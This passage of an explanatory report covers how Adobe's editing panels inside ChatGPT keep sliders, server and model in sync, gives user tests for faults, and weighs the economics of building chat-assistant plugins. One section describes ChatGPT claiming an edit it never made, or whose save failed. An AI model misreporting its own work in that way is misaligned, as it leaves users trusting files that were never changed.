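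The selection needs a reference for the same reason. A mask for a 4,000 × 3,000 pixel photo has 12 million values, one for each pixel. At one byte each, they take up 12 MB before compression, more than the photo. The server can store the mask once, and later messages can refer to it as `sel_3`.

The model can infer very little from these references about how the picture looks. Under the simple brightness formula used earlier for the latte, +12 destroys detail where color values are above 243, but the model can't determine from "+12" whether the milk foam had many such values. It probably saw the original photo when the user attached it, so it may answer questions about the new version by combining the old picture with the new number, which is often good enough for a small change in brightness.

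A text description of an edit is much less reliable when the edit is generative. "Napkin removed" could describe a clean tabletop or one with a gray smear where the napkin was, so the model needs the edited image to judge the result.

OpenAI lets the editor share an edited picture with the model by listing it under `imageIds`. The model then receives the picture on later turns, but the picture must first have a file ID that ChatGPT recognizes. To get one, Adobe's server could return the picture as a file, or the editor could upload it with `window.openai.uploadFile`. Files may therefore still travel back and forth, even though the user doesn't have to upload anything again.

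One way to test this is to ask for a cat beside the cup, then ask ChatGPT which way the cat is facing. The text messages are unlikely to include the answer, so ChatGPT needs the picture to answer reliably. It has a fair chance of guessing correctly, so the test is worth repeating with a second cat. Guests will have to sign in to run this test.

PDF edits are easier to describe. If the freelancer changes "30 days" to "14 days", the editor can send the model the new sentence. But that sentence may not show that the new text runs into the paragraph below or uses a mismatched font, so the user needs to look at the page even when ChatGPT describes the new wording correctly.

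### What Adobe has disclosed about its own panel

Adobe has described the result for users, but it hasn't published the messages that pass between its editor and ChatGPT. When it launched the plugin in August, Adobe said only that the right tools come together "behind the scenes". It hasn't said whether the model receives slider values, the edited picture or a short description. Adobe builds its connectors on MCP, so its panel probably works much like the general method.

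It is also unclear whether the panel uses plugin extensions, the feature OpenAI introduced in September for interactive panels, sidebar entries and file viewers. The timing fits, because Adobe released its editors alongside DevDay. OpenAI's August documentation also lists only four ways for developers to present an interface: a card in the chat, a row of cards, a full-screen view and a small floating window. A side panel isn't among them, so Adobe is probably using something newer.

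None of the available sources confirms this, though. Stout doesn't mention extensions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list many new features for 29 September but mention neither extensions nor Adobe's editors. In late October, the newest entry in the OpenAI changelog was still from August, and the home page of OpenAI's plugin documentation listed only skills, MCP servers and optional interfaces. OpenAI's directory lists the Adobe plugin as one app and seven skills, but the directory may not show extensions.

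For someone editing a photo, the answer matters less than whether the information gets through. Users can check that for themselves.

### When the model has old settings

The tests below check for faults that this design could cause. They aren't based on reports of faults in Adobe's editors. An unimportant photo of several objects, such as a cup, a spoon and a plant on a table, will do for most of the tests.

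Suppose the last brightness value ChatGPT received for the cup was +12. The user then moves the slider to +17, but the new value doesn't reach ChatGPT. If the user types "a bit less", ChatGPT may subtract 4 from 12 and set the brightness to +8, so the user sees a drop of 9 instead of 4.

You can test this by selecting the cup, setting its brightness to an unusual value such as +17, and waiting for the picture to finish updating. Then you can type, "Don't change anything. What is the brightness of the selected area set to?" If ChatGPT answers 17, the value reached the conversation. An editor might send the first change and miss later ones, so it helps to move the slider to −9 and ask again.

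The editor also has to reflect changes made in the conversation. A user can test this by asking ChatGPT to set the brightness to +5 and seeing whether the slider moves there. If it doesn't, the next touch of the slider could bring back the old value.

A user can check whether ChatGPT sees edits made by hand to a PDF by changing a date and asking what date the document now gives. The original text may still be in the conversation from the first upload, so ChatGPT could quote the old date by mistake.

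If any of these tests fails, the user can put the current value in the prompt, as in "The brightness is at +17. Change it to +13." For a PDF, the user can quote the new wording.

### When "it" could mean several things

After a few edits, "make it brighter" could refer to the selected area, the object the user mentioned last or the whole picture. Usually these are the same or easy to tell apart. But if someone selects a spoon with the brush after a long exchange about a cup, "it" could mean either one.

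ChatGPT may edit the right area even if it answers "What have I selected?" incorrectly. A selection made with a brush has no name, so the editor may send ChatGPT only an identifier, such as `sel_4`. ChatGPT couldn't then say that the selected object was a spoon, but it could still pass `sel_4` to Adobe's tool and change the right pixels.

A visible edit is a better test. A user can discuss the cup for a prompt or two, brush over the spoon without naming it, and type "Make it black and white." If only the spoon loses its color, ChatGPT used the selection. If only the cup does, it followed the conversation, and if everything turns gray, it used neither. A wooden spoon works better than a steel one, which has little color to lose.

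Writing "the selected area" is safer than writing "it". Naming the object as well can help ChatGPT detect a conflict. Someone who types "brighten the selected area, the cup" while the spoon is selected might get a question back, at least if the editor has sent the model information about what the selection contains.

### When there are two versions of the file

ChatGPT has to choose one copy of the picture each time it calls a tool, so it can start from an older copy and lose an earlier edit, as in the latte example.

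A version number in every message would make the choice easier. In step 9 of the brightness example, ChatGPT requests version 2. If it requested version 1 instead, a server that checks for newer versions could reject the request, while one that doesn't would edit the old picture. Adobe hasn't said whether its server makes this check.

You can leave the spoon from the last test black and white, then ask in the chat for slightly more contrast in the whole picture. If the spoon comes back in color, ChatGPT started from an older version. The panel could also be using an older version, so after the contrast change you can move a slider by hand and check that the extra contrast is still there.

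Asking ChatGPT which version it plans to use is less reliable, because it can describe the latest version correctly and still pass the wrong reference to the tool. If the wrong version comes back, the simplest fix is again to continue with the right file in a new chat.

### When the work moves to a new chat

Starting a new chat solves the problem of too many versions but loses most of the context. According to OpenAI, an interface's saved state belongs to one open copy of it. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has also sent an anonymous ID for the conversation with tool calls. A partner can use this ID to group the edits made in one conversation, but a new chat has a different ID.

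Engadget reports that signing in lets people save their work across sessions and open files from Adobe's cloud storage, but it doesn't specify how much of the work is saved. A saved picture could reopen without its brush selection, slider positions or any record of the user's requests.

A signed-in user can test whether context carries over by starting a new chat and asking @Adobe to open the latest version of the test photo. The user can then check whether it finds the picture with the gray spoon, whether the old slider values are still there, and whether ChatGPT can list the earlier edits. ChatGPT's Memory feature may supply a vague list of edits, so asking for exact values is a better test. A guest will probably have to start over.

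Reloading the page is different because the conversation stays the same. OpenAI lets an interface restore its saved state when it reopens, and the editor can request a new link to the picture if the old one has expired. Users can check whether Adobe uses these features by refreshing the browser and seeing whether the sliders return to their previous positions.

Before leaving a chat that contains work worth keeping, the user can download the picture and ask ChatGPT for a list of the edits with their settings. The user can check the list against the sliders while they are still on the screen, then paste it into the new chat with the picture.

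### When ChatGPT reports an edit that didn't happen

ChatGPT may write that it has brightened the cup even though its tool call failed or it never made one. The user can usually tell from the panel, where the cup looks unchanged.

A failed save is harder to notice. Suppose an editor brightens the preview in the browser and reports a brightness of +12 to the model before asking the server to save the change. If the server doesn't respond, the panel shows a brighter cup and ChatGPT confirms the change, but the saved picture is still the old one. OpenAI's recommended order avoids this because the editor waits for the server's response before displaying the result. But waiting makes a slider feel slow, so developers have a reason to show the change early.

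Only the downloaded file can show whether an edit worked. To test an image, users can make an obvious change, such as setting a cup to its lowest brightness, and wait for the panel to finish. They can then download the picture and open it outside ChatGPT. For a PDF, they can retype a line, download the file and search it for the new words. If the change is missing, they can wait a little longer and download the file again before assuming that the edit failed.

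The server can also save an edit but have its reply get lost, so ChatGPT reports a failure and the user asks again. Repeating the request does no harm if the tool sets the brightness to +12, but if the tool raises the current brightness by 12, the second call adds another 12. OpenAI asks developers to make tools safe to repeat where possible, and lets them label the ones that are. Users don't see that label in the editor, so it's safer to check the picture before repeating a request that seems to have failed.

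## Deciding whether to put a product inside a chat assistant

Adobe has to keep a slider, a server and a language model in sync for a product that many people will use for free inside another company's software. A smaller software maker might reasonably doubt that this is worth the trouble, but it can start with a cheaper way to offer its product in ChatGPT than building an editor.

### From a few tools to a whole app

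The smallest step is to offer tools with no interface. A company that sells invoicing software could give ChatGPT one tool that creates an invoice and another that lists unpaid ones. The results would appear as ordinary text. These tools are cheap to build, and the company can reuse them in other assistants through MCP, but customers see almost nothing of the product itself.

At DevDay, OpenAI introduced plugin extensions. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*, these let a plugin have its own entry in ChatGPT's sidebar, interactive panels for use during a chat, and viewers for the file types the product supports.

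| Degree | What the customer gets | What it costs the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | Results in the chat | A server, a set of tools and clear descriptions of them |
| Interface in the chat | Previews, buttons and short forms | A small web page to design and test in each host |
| Side panel | Room to edit beside the conversation | Keeping the panel, the server and the chat in agreement |
| Sidebar entry | A way to open the product without a prompt | A product complete enough to be useful when opened this way |
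| File viewer | The maker's software opens a file inside ChatGPT | Coping with whatever files people bring |

A side panel is worth building when customers need to point at things or judge an amount by eye. They need to do this with photographs, maps and floor plans, but not with a currency converter. The invoicing company could probably manage with tools and a preview, since "change the due date to March 3" is a precise instruction.

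The sidebar entry also matters because customers who already like a product can open it directly, without relying on ChatGPT to pick it. A file viewer could be even more valuable, because people open files so often. It is unclear which viewer ChatGPT would use if someone had installed two plugins that open PDFs.

OpenAI is also adding support for a proposed MCP feature that lets an event in a connected app start an automated task. In 杨's example, when a new task appears on a project board, ChatGPT reads the linked documents and drafts a plan while the user is away. A product that works this way may not need a panel.

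### What the maker hopes to gain

OpenAI mainly offers developers an audience. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users and describes ChatGPT as a place where developers can launch "native experiences" for them. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) counted just over 800 million, so the audience has grown by almost half.

Most of those people will never see a given plugin. Adobe's, for example, works only in English. But even 1% of the audience would be 12 million people.

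Many users could arrive through a suggestion. Сизов (2026) reports in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* that ChatGPT will start to offer apps during a conversation when it recognizes that one could help with the task. The user can then connect the app and use it in the conversation. For example, ChatGPT might offer Adobe's editor to someone who asks how to remove a napkin from a photograph. An advertisement has to reach the same person before they need the editor, then persuade them to go somewhere else.

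Adobe's reasons go beyond reaching more people. In its June earnings remarks, Adobe (2026) told investors that demand for new AI tools now often begins in a conversation with a chat assistant or a search for a specific task. People who arrive this way want a result immediately. David Wadhwani, who runs Adobe's creativity and productivity business, said the company had mostly sent new visitors toward a paid plan and would now let more of them start free.

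Shantanu Narayen, Adobe's chief executive until December 1, 2026, compared the plan to Adobe Reader, the free program that made PDFs easy to open and gave Adobe a huge audience for its paid software. The comparison is limited because Adobe owns Reader and can put an upgrade button anywhere in it, whereas OpenAI's rules forbid plugins from promoting upgrades in ChatGPT.

The one encouraging figure about customers who come from assistants concerns shops. On Adobe's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Anil Chakravarthy, whom Adobe later named as Narayen's successor, said that visits to retail sites from AI assistants had risen nearly sevenfold in the 2025 holiday season, and that these visitors were 31% more likely to buy. But they had clicked through to a store, a sign that they were interested in buying something. A user who gets a finished picture inside ChatGPT has no particular reason to visit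 Adobe's website afterward.

A company may also join because it fears losing users to rivals that do. When Adobe's first three apps came out, SiliconANGLE (2025) called ChatGPT a potentially valuable "distribution boost" as Adobe faced competition from companies such as Figma. This reason can hold even if the plugin never makes money. If people get used to making flyers with Canva in ChatGPT, Adobe may find it hard to win them back.

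### What Adobe's accounts show so far

Adobe has published many figures about its free users in 2026, but its prepared remarks for the second quarter include none for users, sign-ups or revenue from ChatGPT or any other assistant. They mention only that people can use Creative Agent, Adobe's conversational helper for creative work, in Claude and ChatGPT. In March, Narayen said Adobe counted more than 850 million monthly users across several kinds of software, including "LLM platforms" (assistants built on large language models), but he gave no separate number for assistants.

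The published summaries of Adobe's third-quarter results, including Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), give no figure for assistants. Nordqvist (2026), in *Adobe revenue rises 13% as its AI subscription business expands*, reports more than a billion monthly users across Adobe's businesses and more than 100 million for its free creative products, but points out that such counts don't show how many people pay.

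The number of free creative users passed 80 million in March, 90 million in June and 100 million in September. The plugin may have had little to do with this steady growth of roughly 10 million a quarter. In June, Adobe defined the group as users of the web and mobile versions of Firefly, Express, Premiere, Photoshop and Lightroom, and it is unclear whether that includes a person who edits a picture in ChatGPT.

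The figures are even less informative because Adobe's third quarter ended on August 28, three weeks after the single plugin came out and a month before the interactive editors did. The first results to cover the editors are due in December.

Adobe has been open about the cost of attracting free users in general. Wadhwani said the change would come "at the cost of short term ARR" (annualized recurring revenue, the value of current subscriptions over a full year). Adobe lowered its expectations for growth from individual subscribers in the second half of 2026 and postponed planned changes to its Creative Cloud plans. A summary of the investors' questions in StatementDog's *Adobe Inc (ADBE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) describes these as price changes that Adobe had delayed but not canceled.

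S&P Global (2026) also concluded that Adobe was putting new users ahead of near-term pricing. Tech Times' *Adobe Freemium AI Strategy* (2026) reported that investors worried free users might arrive faster than Adobe could turn them into paying ones. Chakravarthy's answer in September was to "prove value first" and then work out when to ask new users to pay (quoted in StockStory's *ADBE Q3 Deep Dive*, 2026).

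The best evidence for this plan comes from Firefly. Recurring revenue from the Firefly app and its credit packs grew by about 50% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, so some people are willing to pay after starting with a free AI tool. But Adobe decides when the free allowance runs out and what the user sees next in the Firefly app, and it has less control over both in ChatGPT.

### Who decides which plugin people see

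A company benefits from suggestions in the chat only if ChatGPT suggests its product. OpenAI is changing how it ranks and recommends plugins, both in the directory and in conversations. If Adobe and Canva can both make a party invitation and the user hasn't named either, OpenAI's software chooses between them. A small change in ranking could then send thousands of people to the other company.

Makers already face this in search engines and app stores, and few stay out because of it. They can make a correct match more likely by writing a precise tool description. OpenAI says that users always choose their plugins and approve what each may access. People who have installed a plugin can call it by name or, with an extension, open it from the sidebar.

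These options favor well-known companies. A user may well type "@Adobe" unprompted, but not the name of an invoicing product they have never heard of. Unknown companies therefore have the most to gain from a good recommendation, but they are also the most exposed if the recommendations stop, so it would be unwise for them to close their own websites or cut other marketing because the plugin is doing well.

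Narayen argued in March that new platforms had always added to Adobe's market, citing Windows, Mac, iOS, Android and two web browsers. Adobe did profit from those platforms, but ChatGPT gives OpenAI more influence over an ordinary piece of work than Microsoft ever had over a Photoshop session. People on Windows open Photoshop themselves when they want it, while people using ChatGPT often describe a result and leave OpenAI's model to select the software, if any.

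OpenAI can also change its rules and remove plugins that break them. Adobe is a well-known partner and could probably reach someone at OpenAI if that happened, but a ten-person company should assume that it couldn't.

### Who gets the money and the customer

Neither OpenAI nor Adobe has published the financial terms of the plugin, so outsiders can't tell whether either company pays the other, or whether OpenAI might later ask for a share of the revenue from subscriptions that begin in ChatGPT. A company that expects to keep its product in a chat assistant for years should therefore budget for a possible fee.

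OpenAI has opened two ways for other software companies to receive money, but neither is a share of plugin revenue. The first is the OpenAI Marketplace. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) explains that eligible enterprise customers can buy approved partners' software there with part of what they have already committed to spend with OpenAI. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) counts 32 partners at launch. The marketplace suits companies that sell to large businesses, because the customer doesn't need a new budget.

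The second, "Sign in with ChatGPT", lets people use their ChatGPT plan's allowance inside another company's product. It started with 16 partners. This could be more attractive than a plugin for a small company that spends heavily on AI models, because the customer's plan supplies the AI and the customer stays in the company's product. However, the company still has to attract customers to its product.

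A company that puts its product inside a chat assistant can lose recognition as well as revenue. After Adobe merged its three ChatGPT apps, users no longer had to know whether Photoshop or Express did the work, which is convenient but teaches them less about what Adobe sells. Someone who asks for a napkin to be removed from a photo of a table may remember only that ChatGPT removed it.

The side panel is a partial remedy, because the user spends a few minutes with Adobe's controls and can see what they do. An Adobe account helps more. Once someone signs in to save a file or use a generative tool, Adobe has a relationship with them outside ChatGPT. If they later move to a full application, that is also a natural place to offer a paid plan. A maker with nothing to offer beyond the chat has nowhere to take users next, and should think hard before giving away its main feature there.

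### When the host makes a rival product

OpenAI competes with some of its partners. ChatGPT can create and edit pictures with OpenAI's own image model. At DevDay, OpenAI added Pages, documents where people and AI agents can work together to write plans, do research, and produce charts and pictures. According to 赛博禅心, slides that several people can edit were due a few weeks later.

Shipper describes these as part of an office suite of document, spreadsheet and slide apps meant to replace products such as Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Space, a shared storage area inside ChatGPT, holds the files. He wrote his review there and thought it would easily replace Proof, his old document editor.

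He also found that the host's own software had a practical advantage. When OpenAI's agent edited a Google Doc through a web browser, the changes "practically crawl in", but OpenAI's own documents didn't lag. A plugin should lag less than the browser did, because ChatGPT sends requests directly to the partner's server instead of clicking through a web page. But the host can still build features for itself that partners get later or not at all.

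Adobe's products don't face equal risk:

| Adobe product | Nearest OpenAI feature | How exposed it seems |
|---|---|---|
| Express | Pages, slides and image generation | Most exposed, since many customers want a decent flyer quickly and don't care which software makes it |
| Photoshop | Image generation and editing | Exposed for quick generative edits, less so for exact adjustments and layers |
| Acrobat | Pages | Least exposed, since people receive PDFs from others and have to work with the file as it is |

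This ranking is a judgment, not a forecast. It suggests that makers face more risk if their product mainly turns a short request into a draft than if customers need a particular file format, an exact result or records that the company already holds.

OpenAI would build Pages whether or not Adobe offered a plugin, and Google and Microsoft would have to compete with it either way. A plugin could make Adobe's position somewhat worse, because every tool call passes through ChatGPT, and OpenAI could in principle count which edits people request most. There is no evidence that OpenAI uses Adobe's traffic this way. A company with an unusual feature might still prefer to keep it out of its plugin until the feature has an established market.

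### Four formats in three and a half years

Partners also have to keep up with OpenAI's changes of format, and here there is a record to check.

| Format | Introduced | What a developer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| First plugins | March 2023 | A description of a web service that ChatGPT could call |
| Custom GPTs | November 2023 | Instructions and files for a specialized version of ChatGPT, with optional calls to a web service |
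| Apps | October 2025 | MCP tools and, optionally, an interactive interface |
| Current plugins | July 2026 | A package that can contain apps, skills and, since September, extensions |

OpenAI shut down the first plugins in April 2024, little more than a year after announcing them, and directed people to custom GPTs. Custom GPTs were still available when apps arrived in October 2025, but apps offered interactive interfaces inside the conversation.

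Canva, a popular design service, has had to keep up with changes to ChatGPT. It had a plugin in 2023, a custom GPT in January 2024 and an app in October 2025. Adobe arrived later and still replaced its separate apps after less than eight months. Adobe made that decision itself, but it came four weeks after OpenAI changed its directory.

Developers could reuse much of their work after each change. A web service built for a 2023 plugin could also work with a custom GPT, because both used the same standard for describing it. The move to MCP in 2025 required more new work, but the software that edited the picture could stay the same. An app's tools then carried over into the 2026 plugins. Each time, developers mainly lost things outside the core software, such as the store listing, the installed users, the instructions, and any interface made for the old format.

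A company that puts its product inside ChatGPT does depend on OpenAI, but it can limit that dependence by building its tools to last for years and treating the interface as something it may have to replace within 18 months. If the side panel only pays for itself after four years, the company is betting that OpenAI will stop changing its plans.

### Spreading the risk across assistants

Adobe also offers its tools in other assistants. In June it said that its Creative Agent was available in Claude and would come to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini "soon". The Gemini announcement followed in late September. In its June remarks, Adobe also named WhatsApp as one of the places where people could use its new Acrobat and Express features, but it didn't mention Slack, the workplace chat service.

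Its reach in conversation is therefore fairly wide, but hands-on editing is much less common:

| Product and assistant | Status | Manual editing inside the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe in ChatGPT | Available since December 2025 | Images, designs and PDFs |
| Adobe in Claude | Available | PDFs and designs; none described for images |
| Adobe in Gemini | Announced in September 2026 | Unclear |
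| Adobe in Copilot | Promised in June 2026 | Unclear |
| Canva in ChatGPT | Part of the October 2025 launch | Unclear |
| Figma in ChatGPT | Part of the October 2025 launch | Unclear |

The gaps partly depend on what each assistant supports. In March, Wadhwani said people could expect versions for Copilot, Claude and Gemini "as those platforms support integrated application experiences".

Offering the same tools in several places protects Adobe if it falls out with OpenAI or ChatGPT becomes less popular, but not if people stop opening separate applications and let an assistant choose the software. Adobe would then depend on four hosts, which is better than depending on one, but it would still be a supplier to other companies' products.

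For a small maker, it probably makes sense to offer tools in two or three assistants and an editor in at most one. Each additional interface brings its own reviews, faults and customer questions, and the second-largest assistant will bring in fewer people than the largest.

Canva and Figma are the closest comparisons for Adobe. Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks* reports that both featured in OpenAI's demonstrations at the October 2025 event, two months before Adobe's first apps. Both therefore preceded Adobe, although Futurum Group's *Adobe’s ChatGPT Plugin Bets the Creative Suite on Conversational AI* raises the question of whether they will respond with integrations of their own. Adobe's advantage, if it has one, is in what people can do by hand after the first result appears. Canva and Figma may have added similar controls since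 their launch, so this advantage could be small or already gone.

### A break-even sum

Whether a plugin pays depends on numbers that Adobe hasn't published, but any maker can put its own estimates into a simple formula:

yearly result = (N × c × R) − (N × k) − (L × S) − F

The values below are invented for illustration. They describe a medium-sized software company, not Adobe.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
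|---|---|---|
| N | People who use the plugin in a year | 10 million |
| c | Share who become paying subscribers because of it | 1% |
| R | Yearly revenue from each new subscriber | $120 |
| k | Yearly cost of free edits per user (20 edits at 2 cents) | $0.40 |
| L | Existing subscribers who cancel because the free plugin is enough | 10,000 |
| S | Yearly revenue from each lost subscriber | $240 |
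| F | Yearly cost of building and running the plugin | $3 million |

The plugin brings in 100,000 new subscribers, who pay $12 million. Free edits cost $4 million, lost subscribers $2.4 million, and development $3 million. That leaves $2.6 million.

To find the conversion rate at which the company breaks even, divide the costs by what the company would earn if every user subscribed:

c = (N × k + L × S + F) ÷ (N × R) = $9.4 million ÷ $1,200 million = 0.78%

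The margin for error is small. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Yearly result |
|---|---|
| None | +$2.6 million |
| Only 0.5% of users subscribe | −$3.4 million |
| Free edits cost twice as much | −$1.4 million |
| 40,000 existing subscribers leave | −$4.6 million |
| Twice as many users, and twice as many lost subscribers | +$8.2 million |

The sum covers only one year, so it undervalues the plugin if new subscribers stay longer. If each new subscriber stays for two years, and each lost subscriber would have done the same, the result rises to $12.2 million with the other costs unchanged. Adobe makes this argument when it talks about lifetime value. The argument is risky unless the company knows how long its customers stay.

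The cost of offering free edits depends heavily on which edits are free. Changing brightness takes very little computing, while a generative edit runs a large model. Adobe's plugin reserves its generative tools for people who sign in, which limits what Adobe spends on guests and gives it an account for each person who uses those tools. Other companies could do the same without building an editor.

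Lost subscribers are easy to forget because they don't appear in any report on the plugin. In this example, each one cancels out the revenue from two new subscribers. The main risk is subscribers who pay for a full product but use only a small part of it, such as someone with an Acrobat subscription who only combines a few PDFs each month. Professionals who need layers and masks are unlikely to leave Photoshop for a panel in ChatGPT. A maker can estimate how many light users it has from its usage data before it decides which tools to offer free.

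Adobe is so large that even a successful plugin might not noticeably change its accounts. Its total ARR was $27.5 billion at the end of the third quarter, so the $12 million in the example would add about 0.04%. Raising ARR by 1% would take about 2.3 million new subscribers at $120 a year. If 1% of plugin users subscribed, Adobe would need about 229 million plugin users, or nearly a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly audience. The silence in Adobe's earnings remarks is therefore weak evidence that the plugin is failing.

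Adobe's existing business also provides a rough check on the assumptions. In the second quarter, Adobe earned $1.85 billion from subscriptions for business professionals and consumers, and Acrobat and Express had more than 850 million monthly users. That is about $8.70 a year per user, averaged across everyone from free users to large companies that pay a lot. The example assumes $1.20 per plugin user. This is a guess, but it seems right to assume much less than $8.70 for people who may have come for a single free edit.

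Futurum suggests watching whether plugin users convert to paid plans at a higher rate than people who reach Adobe by other routes. That comparison would be useful, but it isn't enough to judge whether the plugin is worthwhile. The plugin can be profitable even with a low conversion rate if it reaches people who would never have visited Adobe's website, and a high rate can mislead if many of the new subscribers were about to buy anyway.

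The maker could get a better answer from a staged release, if the host allows one. It could offer the plugin in some countries and hold it back in similar ones for three months, then compare new subscriptions and cancellations in the two groups. This would measure customers gained and lost, including those who cancel without mentioning ChatGPT.

Such a trial can begin with tools alone. If users keep correcting a request with "a bit less" or "no, the other one", they are struggling to put the edit into words, and a side panel might help them. If they take the first result and leave satisfied, the company can skip building one.
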